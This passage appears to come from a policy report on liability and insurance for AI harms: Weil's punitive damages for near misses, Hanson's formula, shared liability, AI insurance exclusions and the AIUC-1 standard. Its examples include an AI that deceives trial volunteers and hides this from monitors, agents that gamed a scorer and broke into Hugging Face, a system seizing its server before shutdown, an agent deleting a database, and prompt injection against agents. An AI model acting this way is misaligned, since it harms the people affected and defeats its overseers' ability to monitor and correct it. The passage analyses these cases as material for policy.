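In 2025, Trout asked which AI developers could pay an unexpected bill of $20 billion. He chose that figure because it is roughly the most commercial insurers would cover for a single company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid, because their assets and annual revenues were in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere would probably have gone bankrupt. They owned few assets a court could seize and sell, and their engineers could leave, since California does not enforce agreements not to join a competitor.

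The companies in between were harder to judge. Investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion and OpenAI at $300 billion, but both were losing money. Their ability to pay depended on whether their investors would put in more money after a disaster or try to get out. xAI had little revenue but had a very large computing cluster and the backing of Elon Musk.

The leading start-ups have since grown many times over, and xAI has become part of SpaceX. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion. Each round was larger than the $20 billion judgment in Trout's test, so a judgment of that size would probably no longer bankrupt Anthropic or OpenAI, although much of the money is meant for chips and data centres.

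But $20 billion would cover only a small catastrophe. The law professor Gabriel Weil put the limit of insurance at about $10 billion on the AXRP podcast (*Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*). American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so $10 billion would pay for about 1,000 deaths, and Trout's $20 billion for about 2,000. A million deaths would come to $10 trillion. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives two real disasters for comparison: Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. The largest technology companies, and perhaps OpenAI and Anthropic, could survive a bill the size of Katrina's, but none of them could pay for a pandemic.

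A high valuation also does more to deter a company than to compensate its victims. Most of a start-up's value lies in profits that investors hope it will make later. The owners would lose those future profits in a bankruptcy, so the profits count towards *W*. But victims could not collect them, because the company would be worth far less once its model had caused a catastrophe.

Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that limited assets were not the industry's main problem. He doubts that Musk or OpenAI's Sam Altman would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share matters at least as much, as do overconfidence and the fact that rivals benefit from any safety research a company pays for. This is a reasonable guess about two unusual people, but it concerns money that a company might lose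 one day, and a bill it has to pay while still in business might affect it more.

### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) makes the best-known proposal for dealing with harms that are too large to pay for. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes that nobody could compensate, which he calls *uninsurable risks*. Some would bankrupt the developer and its insurers, and others would leave no working courts or no survivors. Since nobody could collect damages afterwards, he wants courts to wait until a smaller accident reveals such a risk and then charge the developer for having run it.

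The first of the plan's two main parts is strict liability. Weil wants courts to treat the training and release of advanced AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, as they already treat the use of explosives. Negligence law would rarely cover the decision to release a risky system in the first place. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a developer that runs all the standard tests before releasing a model is unlikely to be liable if a criminal then gets around its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

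The second part uses *punitive damages*, which a court adds to the victim's compensation, usually to punish malicious or reckless behaviour. Weil would award them after a *near miss*, a limited harm that shows a much larger one could easily have happened. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from the humans and the other AI system meant to monitor it. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm and sue.

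The hundred claimants' compensation comes to $10 million. But the case also showed that the developer released a system willing to deceive its supervisors, and a similar system with larger ambitions might have waited for a chance to do something worse. If the jury decides that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm was $2 billion, so Weil would award each claimant another $20 million.

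An award equal to the expected harm is too small unless the developer was certain to have a near miss. If a system has a 0.01% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion, and the developer should expect to pay that much for running the risk. But if there is only a 2% chance that a related near miss will come to court, a $1 billion award costs the developer an average of $20 million, a fiftieth of what it should pay. The award would have to be $50 billion. If the chance is 0.5%, the award would have to be $200 billion, and the developer may again be unable to pay.

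The more detailed formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* can make this correction. In slightly simplified notation, a claimant receives

*S = N · (c/C) · (e/E)*

*N* is the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes, *c* is the claimant's own compensation, and *C* is the total payable harm that the developer should have expected to cause. In the example, a 2% chance of a $10 million near miss makes *C* equal to $200,000. The claimants' combined compensation of $10 million is fifty times *C*, so they receive fifty times *N*, or $50 billion. Weil defines *C* as expected harm, but describes a jury estimating it by adding up the harm the system actually did. That would make *C* $10 million and reduce the award to $1 billion. Any law based on the formula would need to specify whether *C* is expected or actual harm.

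The last part, *e/E*, gives more money to claimants whose injuries are more closely connected to the catastrophe. The elasticity *e* equals 1 if precautions that halve the claimant's expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%. *E* is the average elasticity across all the payable harms. An extra check on consent forms might have protected the trial's volunteers without making the system any less deceptive, in which case their injuries would have a low elasticity.

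Juries would estimate *N* from what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system, without raising the figure just because an accident followed. Weil suggests that experts could list the ways a system might cause a catastrophe, then test whether it is capable of each one and how likely it is to attempt it. He would also put part of the damages into a fund for AI safety. He wants legislatures to announce the rules before the first case because developers can respond only to a penalty they expect. He still advocated strict liability and punitive damages in a February talk at Harvard College (2026).

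The Hugging Face break-in looks like the kind of case he had in mind, since one of his examples in the AXRP interview is a system that takes over the server it runs on before somebody shuts it down. A jury would have had to decide how much larger the danger was, given that hundreds of agents had cooperated, but mostly to trick a scorer. The prospect of a multibillion-dollar award might also have changed Hugging Face's mind about suing.

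### What American courts would allow

Punitive damages on this scale would be new. Most American states require proof of malice, recklessness or something similar before a jury can award them. In those states, a developer that had tested its system carefully and honestly believed it was safe would not have to pay them.

The US Constitution is a bigger obstacle, because the Supreme Court has held that extreme punitive awards violate due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the court rejected a $145 million punitive award on top of $1 million in compensation and said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. The punitive award in Weil's clinical trial example is 200 times the compensation, and the corrected $50 billion award would be 5,000 times.

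Some precedent supports him. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court said this reasoning applied to potential harm to the claimant, and that juries could not punish a company for injuring people outside the case. Those people would include nearly everyone who would have died in an AI catastrophe.

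Weil replies that punitive damages should make up for cases in which ordinary compensation deters too little, a purpose that has nothing to do with malice. State legislatures could remove the malice requirement. He also argues that a statute would give developers fair warning, which is one of the Supreme Court's concerns. A statute would not obviously answer the court's other concern, about punishing a defendant for harm to people who aren't part of the lawsuit. A legislature might do better to call the payment a charge for risk and send the money to a public fund.

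Weil does not expect judges to make the change themselves. He told AXRP that Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, scholars more prestigious than he is, had made a similar case for reforming punitive damages decades earlier, and courts had not followed their advice either.

### Putting a number on the risk

Even with the law's support, a jury would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Trout (*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, 2024) expects these estimates to be improvised and to vary widely between courts. Developers might then decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety research. Trout prefers a fee that the government would set in advance, based on a survey of experts.

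Experts also disagree about the risk. Friedman cites a survey of more than 2,500 experts in which the median respondent put the chance that AI causes an event on the scale of human extinction at 5%, and a tenth put it at 25% or more. A jury would need to estimate only the risk that came from one company's decision about one system. Two sincere expert witnesses could easily put that risk at one in 10,000 and one in a million, which in the $10 trillion example would lead to awards of $50 billion and $500 million.

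Weil answers that every policy on AI risk depends on an estimate like this, even if nobody writes it down. A regulator deciding how strict to be must make one before anything has gone wrong, while a jury has seen how a particular system failed. This is a good argument against regulators who claim to need no estimate, but it is less persuasive against Trout's fee, which would also rest on an explicit estimate and could collect money before any accident.

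Weil also argues that juries do not have to be accurate, as long as their awards are not consistently too high or too low, because a company that cares about its average costs will respond to the average award. This works only if the company can pay even the largest awards. Suppose half of all juries would award nothing and the other half $200 billion. The average award is $100 billion, but a developer that can pay at most $100 billion pays an average of only $50 billion. Random errors therefore reduce the amount a developer can expect to pay for the largest risks, even if juries are right on average.

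Robin Hanson, an economist, suggested an earlier scheme that would leave juries less to guess. Hanson's *Foom Liability* takes its name from "foom", a slang word for an AI that improves itself so quickly that nobody can stop it. He too would combine strict liability with extra damages and compulsory insurance. Total damages would be

*D = (M + H) · F^N*

*H* is the harm done. Lawmakers would choose *M*, a fixed sum, and *F*, a number greater than 1. *N* in this formula is a count of how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm:

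- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it had a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole property from others

A jury could answer most of these questions without estimating the chance of human extinction. But if *M* is $1 million, *H* is $9 million and *F* is 10, a fourth warning sign raises damages from $10 billion to $100 billion, so the lawyers would fight over whether a misleading log entry was intentional deception.

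Weil objects that many of the signs are matters of degree, that Hanson gives them all equal weight, and that the result follows the actual risk only loosely. The first objection is the most serious, because it undermines the scheme's main attraction, its predictability. Weil accepts that a legislature could usefully enact a better formula if someone devised one with quantities that juries can estimate, but neither his own formula nor Hanson's meets that standard yet.

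### Hidden and missing near misses

Punitive damages for near misses could also lead developers to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. A company might train its models not to do anything embarrassing in public but leave the underlying problem unfixed. That could make things worse, because everyone else learns about the danger from small incidents.

Weil's formula is meant to remove the benefit of reducing near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the developer of the system with a 0.01% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm has $100 billion to lose. If it reduces the chance of a near miss from 2% to 1% but leaves the chance of a catastrophe unchanged, the correct award rises from $50 billion to $100 billion. The developer can still pay that amount, so its expected payment remains $1 billion, and it saves only on ordinary compensation.

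This protection fails when the probability of a near miss is below 1%. At 0.5%, the award should be $200 billion, but the developer can pay only half of it, so its expected payment falls to $500 million. At 0.1%, the expected payment is $100 million. A developer that can make near misses rare enough therefore avoids most of the charge while running the same risk. The jury would also have to estimate how rare near misses had become, and the developer would have the best evidence.

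Weil accepts a version of this limit. Punitive damages can cover harms up to the largest amount that a developer and its insurers can pay, multiplied by the number of near misses for every catastrophe. In the example, a 2% chance of a near miss gives a ratio of 200 to 1, so for a developer with $100 billion, punitive damages can cover harms up to $20 trillion. A 0.5% chance gives a ratio of 50 to 1 and a limit of $5 trillion, half of what this catastrophe would cost.

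Nobody knows the true ratio, and it probably differs between kinds of catastrophe. Weil told AXRP that a dangerous system might well reveal itself early because it had a narrow goal, did not care about getting caught afterwards, or tried to seize control and failed. But a more capable system might behave well until it was confident of success, so no smaller lawsuit would come before the catastrophe. An engineered virus could also cause a pandemic on its first release.

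Weil acknowledges that his plan would not work for risks like these, and he repeats the point in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. He suggests that if near misses turn out to be unlikely, the government might have to approve AI systems before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. He adds that the plan can work even if no near miss happens, because developers who believe that one is likely and would be ruinous may take enough care to avoid it. But the developers who most need deterring may be the ones who think a near miss is unlikely.

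### The cost of strict liability

Weil's plan starts from strict liability. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) argues that strict liability would make people pay for the same insurance twice. This is one of the strongest recent arguments against strict liability, and it is unrelated to extinction.

Many scholars favour strict liability for AI companies because victims will rarely be able to prove negligence or a defect. The companies' liability insurance would then compensate the victims. According to estimates that Trout cites, liability insurers already make about 90% of payments to people who win liability claims. Geistfeld points out that many of these people also have health insurance, which covers part of the same loss. They pay for both policies, through their own premiums and through the price of the company's products, and a large expansion of liability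 would greatly increase this double cover.

Strict liability is therefore worth having only if it prevents more harm than the extra insurance costs. If it prevented $10 million of injuries a year but added $15 million to the cost of insuring against the rest, the people it was supposed to protect would be worse off, even though they had fewer accidents.

This argument is strong for everyday injuries to customers but weaker for harms that customers' buying choices do not deter. Hugging Face was not paying for the agents that attacked it, so it would not have paid for OpenAI's liability cover through higher prices. A catastrophe would also far exceed what the victims' own insurance could pay, so much less of the developer's liability cover would duplicate it. A legislature could account for both arguments by keeping negligence for ordinary injuries and applying strict liability only to large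 accidents that harm outsiders. Trout has proposed roughly such a rule, with a limit on total liability.

### Making other companies pay

When a company has too few assets for liability to deter it, the law can also put somebody else's money at risk. Shavell suggests holding a parent company or an employer liable if it has assets and can control the company or person causing the danger. He is less enthusiastic about requiring companies to own a minimum amount before they can operate. A chemical plant might have an expected accident cost of $100,000 and a worst case of several million. Requiring $2 million in assets would shut out careful owners who could easily afford the $100,000. An asset requirement high enough to cover an AI catastrophe would shut out every developer.

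Friedman wants to extend liability to a developer's competitors. Under *shared residual liability*, a developer that caused a catastrophe would first pay everything it could. The other leading developers would then have to split the rest, with companies that the government considered riskier paying larger shares. American states have a similar arrangement for insurance companies. When one fails, the other insurers in the state help pay its policyholders.

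Suppose there are five leading developers with $100 billion each, and one of them runs the $1 trillion risk from the start of this section. Friedman's rule does not change what that developer itself can lose, so it still prefers to spend $230 million and leave a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. But its four rivals now face a combined expected loss of $400 million. Spending another $161 million would cut the chance to 0.02% and the rivals' expected loss to $80 million. The rivals would be $320 million better off, so they have good reason to press for the extra spending, or even to pay for it. They might do this by agreeing on common safety rules, hiring outside inspectors or sharing their safety tools. Friedman would exempt such agreements from competition law if necessary.

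The pressure would work only if rivals knew what was happening in one another's laboratories, and AI companies guard that information closely. If OpenAI itself needed days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own test, a competitor would have been unlikely to notice it sooner. Each rival would also have a reason to leave the inspecting to the other three.

Friedman suggests dividing the bill according to factors such as a company's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These are easy to measure, but a company could lower its share only by becoming smaller, not by becoming more careful. In his 2024 paper, Trout makes the same criticism of the fees that the American government charged nuclear plants. The fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, so they gave its operator no reason to run it more safely once it was built.

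Friedman also worries about making the company responsible spend all its money. That company might be close to an important safety discovery, and its bankruptcy could send its staff and technology to a more reckless owner. He suggests that the others could start paying before it runs out of money, perhaps through loans. But a company that expects its rivals to rescue it has less to lose, so this would bring back some of the problem the scheme was meant to solve. And the five developers in the example could raise only $500 billion between them, so a $1 trillion catastrophe would bankrupt all five, including the careful ones, and still leave half of the victims' losses unpaid.

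## What insurers exclude, cover and require

Insurers can require safeguards only from companies they are willing to cover. In 2026, large American insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from their standard policies, while a few specialist insurers sell policies written for AI.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that handles refunds for online shops and applies for $10 million of liability insurance. The insurer has to decide whether to cover the company, at what price and on what conditions. Insurers call this *underwriting*.

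On the application form, insurers ask what the agent does, which model it runs on, which accounts it can reach and what has gone wrong before. Underwriters at the insurer Beazley now ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. In *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, Chubb, another large insurer, advises buyers to document who is responsible for AI and to check their suppliers before renewing their cover. Written answers are easy to give and hard to verify, so some specialists also want a technical test, such as trying to trick the agent into refunding purchases that nobody made.

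The insurer then declines, accepts or asks for changes. It might cover the agent only if a person approves every refund above $500. This is the most direct way for insurance to create a product requirement, because the company must meet the requirement to get the policy.

A safeguard can also lower the price. In simplified form, the premium is

*(1 + m) · p(x) · min(H, L)*

where *L* is the most the policy will pay and *m* is the insurer's margin for expenses, profit and uncertainty. With a 5% yearly chance of a $4 million claim and a margin of 50%, the premium is $300,000. If an automatic cap on refunds halves the chance of a claim, the premium falls to $150,000, so the company gains by installing any such cap that costs less than $150,000 a year. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI site, compares this to car insurance, where safe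 drivers pay less.

An insurer that cannot tell whether the cap exists would charge companies with and without one the same price, perhaps $225,000, and the careful company would lose its discount. According to CSIS, the most basic obstacle to insuring AI is that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what they use them for or whether the promised controls are real.

The policy limit weakens the incentive that premiums give companies to prevent very large harms, even when the insurer knows all the risks. Suppose the agent also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, because criminals could take it over and use it against banks. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the insurer would pay at most $10 million, so this risk adds only $1,500 to the premium. A precaution that removed the risk would be worth $100,000 a year to society but would save the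 company only $1,500 in premiums.

Once the policy starts, the insured company may have to keep logs, report incidents and tell the insurer about major changes. Changes are a particular problem for AI because the supplier of the underlying model may replace it during the policy, and the agent may then behave differently from how it did when the insurer tested it.

Finally, a shop sues the company, and the company files a claim with its insurer. The insurer checks whether the policy covers the loss, whether an exclusion applies and whether the company told the truth on its application. If the company wrote that a person approved large refunds and nobody did, the insurer may refuse to pay. The possibility of refusal gives the company a reason to keep its promises, but a refusal can leave the shop suing a company that has no money.

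### The exclusions

Until recently, ordinary business policies did not mention AI, so they covered many AI accidents by default. Insurers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes the standard forms that most American liability insurers use, introduced three optional *exclusions*, clauses that remove a kind of loss from cover. Its parent company, Verisk, described them to the trade magazine Carrier Management:

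- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Advertising injury includes defamation and some copyright claims.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI as a learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). That includes almost every chatbot and agent. The phrase "arising out of" is also broad. Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for one cost estimate. The exclusion could still apply if the estimate contributed to a later accident (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Courts usually read unclear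 exclusions narrowly, but no leading case has yet tested these AI exclusions.

W. R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. According to Carrier Management, it removes coverage for claims over any use or development of AI, and even over a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's material was AI-generated.

By April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use ISO's forms or their own equivalents, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026. The Information reported that state regulators approved over 80% of large insurers' requests, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most (summarised in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush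 In*).

*Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, published by the insurance agents' association Big "I", gives a lower figure. It relies on Insuraviews, which sells filing data to insurers. Insuraviews found that between January and late April regulators had approved just over 41% of the filings and rejected fewer than 1%. The rest were presumably awaiting a decision. Regulators who rejected filings objected to overly broad wording, poor definitions of generative AI, conflicts with state AI laws, and clauses that freed the insurer from defending its customer in court.

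Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level filings by 31 July, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were in force. Nobody has published a count of the policies that carry an exclusion. According to Big "I", an insurer may use a filed form only for its riskiest customers, or never. In September most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to the page title of Rosanes (2026), *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*.

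About 40% of the generative AI exclusions in the Insuraviews data were for umbrella and excess policies, which start paying when a company's ordinary cover runs out. Insurers are therefore withdrawing first from the largest losses. They say they worry that one mistake can produce many claims. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI inspection camera that passes an entire production run of faulty goods, when a human inspector might have missed a single item. AIG told Illinois regulators that claims over generative AI would probably increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

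Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, argues that exclusions keep insurance available, because without them an underwriter worried about AI might refuse to insure a business at all. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Each position suits the speaker's company, since Verisk sells forms to insurers and Marsh earns money by finding cover for insurers' customers. Chubb has taken both sides. Months after it filed for exclusions, its chief executive, Evan Greenberg, said the industry had to "put arms around" AI liability, according to Hemenway (2026) in *Chubb CEO Greenberg*.

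### What an exclusion does to safety

In theory, an exclusion could make some companies more careful, because it removes the moral hazard of a silent policy. A company that knows about the exclusion and can pay for its own accidents has as much reason to prevent them as one with perfectly priced insurance. But many companies are judgment-proof, and others will not learn of the exclusion until they make a claim.

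An exclusion also removes the same cover from a company that buys excellent safeguards as from one that buys none, and no underwriter visits either company to suggest improvements. It may even discourage companies from keeping detailed logs, which victims need to find out which system harmed them, because the insurer can refuse a claim if the logs show that AI contributed to the accident.

CSIS says that insurers are "regulating by withdrawal" and that, for many businesses, an activity without insurance is effectively prohibited. The evidence so far does not show that businesses are stopping their use of AI. In a survey of more than 1,000 contracting-industry leaders by ServiceTitan, a software company, 38% of contractors reported a measurable effect from AI on their business in 2026, up from 17% in 2025. Insurers were filing exclusions for these firms during this period. Many contractors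 may still have their cover, or may have lost it without knowing.

Insuraviews expects insurers to use two kinds of exclusion: some would remove cover for all AI losses, and others would restore it for AI use that a company discloses and an auditor can check. Under the second kind, a company would have to meet a safety requirement, or at least a record-keeping one, to be covered.

### Policies written for AI

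*Affirmative cover* is insurance that names AI losses as covered. The oldest such product is Munich Re's aiSure, which dates from 2018. An AI vendor promises its customers a certain level of performance, for example that its software will catch 95% of fraudulent payments. If the software falls short, the vendor owes its customers compensation and Munich Re covers the cost. Munich Re therefore has to judge how well the software works and how quickly its performance might decline as conditions change, which is called *model drift*. CSIS gives the example of a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re itself evaluated before insuring it. The guarantee covers only the vendor's customers, so a family whose mortgage application the tool wrongly rejected could not claim under it.

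Three newer companies sell liability policies, which can also pay outsiders who win a claim. Armilla launched its policy in April 2025 and raised the limit to $25 million in January 2026. The policy covers errors by AI models and failures by agents. Armilla also consults public lists of AI security threats when pricing a related product warranty. Testudo began underwriting in January 2026 for mid-sized companies. It tracks US lawsuits over generative AI, so it learns more about what companies get sued for than about how any one system behaves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million and ties its cover to an audit against its own safety standard, AIUC-1.

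Armilla, Testudo and AIUC are managing general agents. They design and sell policies, but other insurers, often at Lloyd's of London, pay most or all of the losses. An agent paid mainly by commission has less to lose from a dangerous customer than the insurer behind it does, although that insurer can stop backing an agent whose customers keep having accidents.

PYMNTS reports annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand, and coverage limits from $2 million to $50 million. Trades Coverage found no replacement policy from an "admitted" insurer, meaning one licensed by a state whose guarantee fund protects customers if the insurer fails. By contrast, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO excluded cyber losses from its standard forms.

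These limits are large for a company that sells refund software but tiny for a frontier developer. CSIS says that OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. Such a developer would lose little if a specialist insurer refused it a $50 million policy. Insurers have much more influence over the smaller companies that build products on its models. Those companies could put pressure on developers by choosing safer models, but CSIS notes that AI vendors usually cap their liability to customers, which leaves most of the cost with the smaller company.

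### What AIUC-1 checks

AIUC-1 is the clearest example of an AI insurer putting its requirements in writing. The January 2026 version has 49 requirements under six headings, according to LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. The table draws on summaries from CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

| Heading | What an auditor looks for | Who mainly benefits |
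|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Limits on what the agent can read; protection against leaks and copyright violations | Customers, and people whose data or work the agent uses |
| Security | Attempts to hijack the agent or get around its rules; access controls | The company and its customers |
| Safety | Outside testing for harmful answers; human review of flagged ones | Users |
| Reliability | Tests for invented facts and for unauthorised use of other software | Customers |
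| Accountability | A named person in charge; approval steps; a plan for failures; checks on suppliers | The company |
| Society | Barriers to using the agent for cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons | Outsiders |

Auditors cannot rely on paperwork alone, because the security, safety and reliability headings require adversarial testing, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. In these tests, which Mindgard sells, someone deliberately tries to make the agent fail. Some safety requirements also change the product. Open Cybersecurity's list includes one for a control that lets users pause, stop or redirect the agent.

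Reliability tests could have helped PocketOS, the rental platform whose coding agent deleted its database. Running a destructive command during a routine task is close to the "unauthorized tool calls" that the standard tests for. But the deletion was a product accident of a kind that customers would ask about anyway.

Outsiders get less attention. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Societal Safety Controls* covers two requirements under the last heading. F001 addresses cyber misuse, such as writing malware or planning an attack, and F002 addresses help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both concern people who ask an agent for something dangerous. If an agent starts an attack that nobody requested, the relevant checks are mostly those on access and unauthorised actions, which also protect customers.

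CompliancePoint recommends AIUC-1 to companies that want to build trust with potential business customers, who may ask for a certificate before they buy. A developer has no such reason to certify a model without customers, like the unreleased one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, which was running in an internal test. The summaries describe tests of what an agent does when somebody attacks or misleads it, but none of whether the agent would deceive its own testers.

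Most of the work also falls on the company that deploys the agent. Aguardic's *The AI Agent Security Standard. Now Enforceable as Code* says its software fully handles 13 of 17 representative requirements by automatically checking outputs, code and documents. Aguardic sells the software, but the claim is plausible because a company can add filters and logs around a model that another company trained. A refund company could pass much of an audit without its model supplier changing anything.

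The people who shaped the standard may explain its priorities. More than 100 security chiefs from Fortune 500 companies helped build it, according to Open Cybersecurity's *The standard for AI agent security, safety and reliability*, and their job is to protect their own companies. The software-quality site arc42 cautions that AIUC is a single small company with a commercial interest in its standard's success. AIUC has a reason to make the standard effective, since accidents among certified companies would lead to claims, but also to keep it easy enough that companies will buy.

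### Mapping the market

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to show which AI risks insurers cover and exclude. It compares 55 AI threats, mostly from published security catalogues, with 26 insurance products and exclusions as of May 2026. The paper reports no financial interest in the companies studied.

For each of the 1,430 combinations of product and threat, three people independently decided whether public documents showed that the product covered the threat, excluded it, left the matter unclear or did not address it. Language models helped them find evidence. The three discussed their disagreements and used the more cautious classification when they could not agree. They found cover in 243 combinations, exclusion in 91 and unclear wording in 127. The other 969 were irrelevant or lacked evidence.

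From this they drew four tiers:

1. *Affirmatively insured.* Several products cover invented facts, copyright infringement, data leaks, bias and model drift.
2. *Silent.* Older policies might pay, depending on the wording. One example is harm from AI tools that employees use without permission.
3. *Actively excluded.* Some insurers refuse risks that others accept, such as AI-generated drawings by architects and engineers.
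4. *Outside conventional insurance.* This tier contains deliberate lies about a company's AI, designs that leave an agent open to attack, and dependence on a few model suppliers, where one failure could hit thousands of policyholders at once.

Vulnerable agent designs are the case where insurers could do the most for safety. An agent is vulnerable if it can read private data, takes in material from strangers and can send messages out. A stranger can hide instructions in a web page or email, and the agent may follow them and send the private data out. Filters catch about 95% of known tricks, which is too few when an attacker can keep trying. The reliable fix is to remove one of the three abilities. No insurance product in the study clearly covered or excluded this weakness. Leung and colleagues suggest that underwriters ask about it when they choose customers and set conditions, before trying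 to price it. An insurer could refuse to cover agents with all three abilities, which would set a requirement for the product's design.

The first tier also shows that a policy with a fixed limit can cover a chatbot's mistakes, even if nobody can insure everything that AI might do. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, which found that generative AI fails three of nine standard insurability tests outright. Those tests concern the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses and the insurer's lack of information. But Leung and colleagues apply a shorter version of the tests to each threat separately, and find that invented facts and model drift pass all of them.

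Of the 461 combinations where they found any position, 52.7% were cover, but this figure may overstate how much AI risk insurers accept. They counted a product as covering a threat if it was marketed that way, and they warn that actual contracts would support far fewer cases. They also coded the ISO forms as excluding only three threats, although a literal reading could exclude many more. And they counted every product equally, so a start-up's policy has the same weight as an ISO form, even though ISO forms underlie about 82% of American property and casualty policies, according to a law firm's estimate cited by PYMNTS.

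No insurer has published a full record of claims under its AI policies. A companion study compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, which appeared in none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Some of this mismatch may come from the data, because fraud is more likely to make the news than a sales forecast that slowly gets worse. Still, insurers seem to have started with the losses that are easiest to write into a contract.

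### The missing infrastructure

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry worked together. It proposes an "insurance stack" with eight components: incident data collection, catastrophe modelling, standards, contract design, risk selection, pricing, monitoring and claims management. It treats the worst disasters as separate risks that need special financial arrangements and possibly state support.

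With better data, the refund company's insurer could estimate how often such agents fail, and with a shared standard it would know what to test. Through risk selection and pricing, it would use the results to decide whether to cover the company and how much to charge. Monitoring would catch a model update in June that invalidated January's test. AIUC-1 and Testudo's lawsuit records are early versions of some of these pieces, but each belongs to a company with competitors, and companies do not usually give rivals the data they use to set prices. The report also warns that agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, so past losses may be a poor guide to future ones.

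CSIS would also start with incident data, because its other proposals depend on that data. It wants a federal database modelled on the one American pilots use to report safety problems. AIUC has suggested to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that incident records should include the cause of each failure, the control that limited the loss and any harm avoided. With enough of these records, insurers could learn which safeguards justify a discount.

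Insurers' own claims files could not supply all of this, because they leave out victims who, like Hugging Face, decide not to sue.

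## Whether insurers have made other industries safer

Insurers have long tried to prevent accidents in other industries. Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that in 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance company in Philadelphia that encouraged residents to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. American car insurers set up a crash-testing institute in 1959, nearly a decade before the federal government acted, and lobbied for airbags. Deaths per mile driven fell by 90% over the twentieth century, but better roads, emergency medicine and drink-driving laws also helped, so that figure doesn't measure the insurers' contribution.

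Law professors have argued for years about whether such cases are typical. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, hold that insurers can do much of a safety regulator's work and sometimes do it better. To set a price, an insurer must estimate how much harm an activity will cause and which precautions are worth their cost. After an accident, it must find out who caused what. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that government regulators generally have no better information and are not paid for performance. An insurer that has already collected its premium keeps the money it would have paid in claims for each accident it prevents. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, list seven ways in which liability insurers act like regulators, including research, advice on preventing losses and dealings with public officials.

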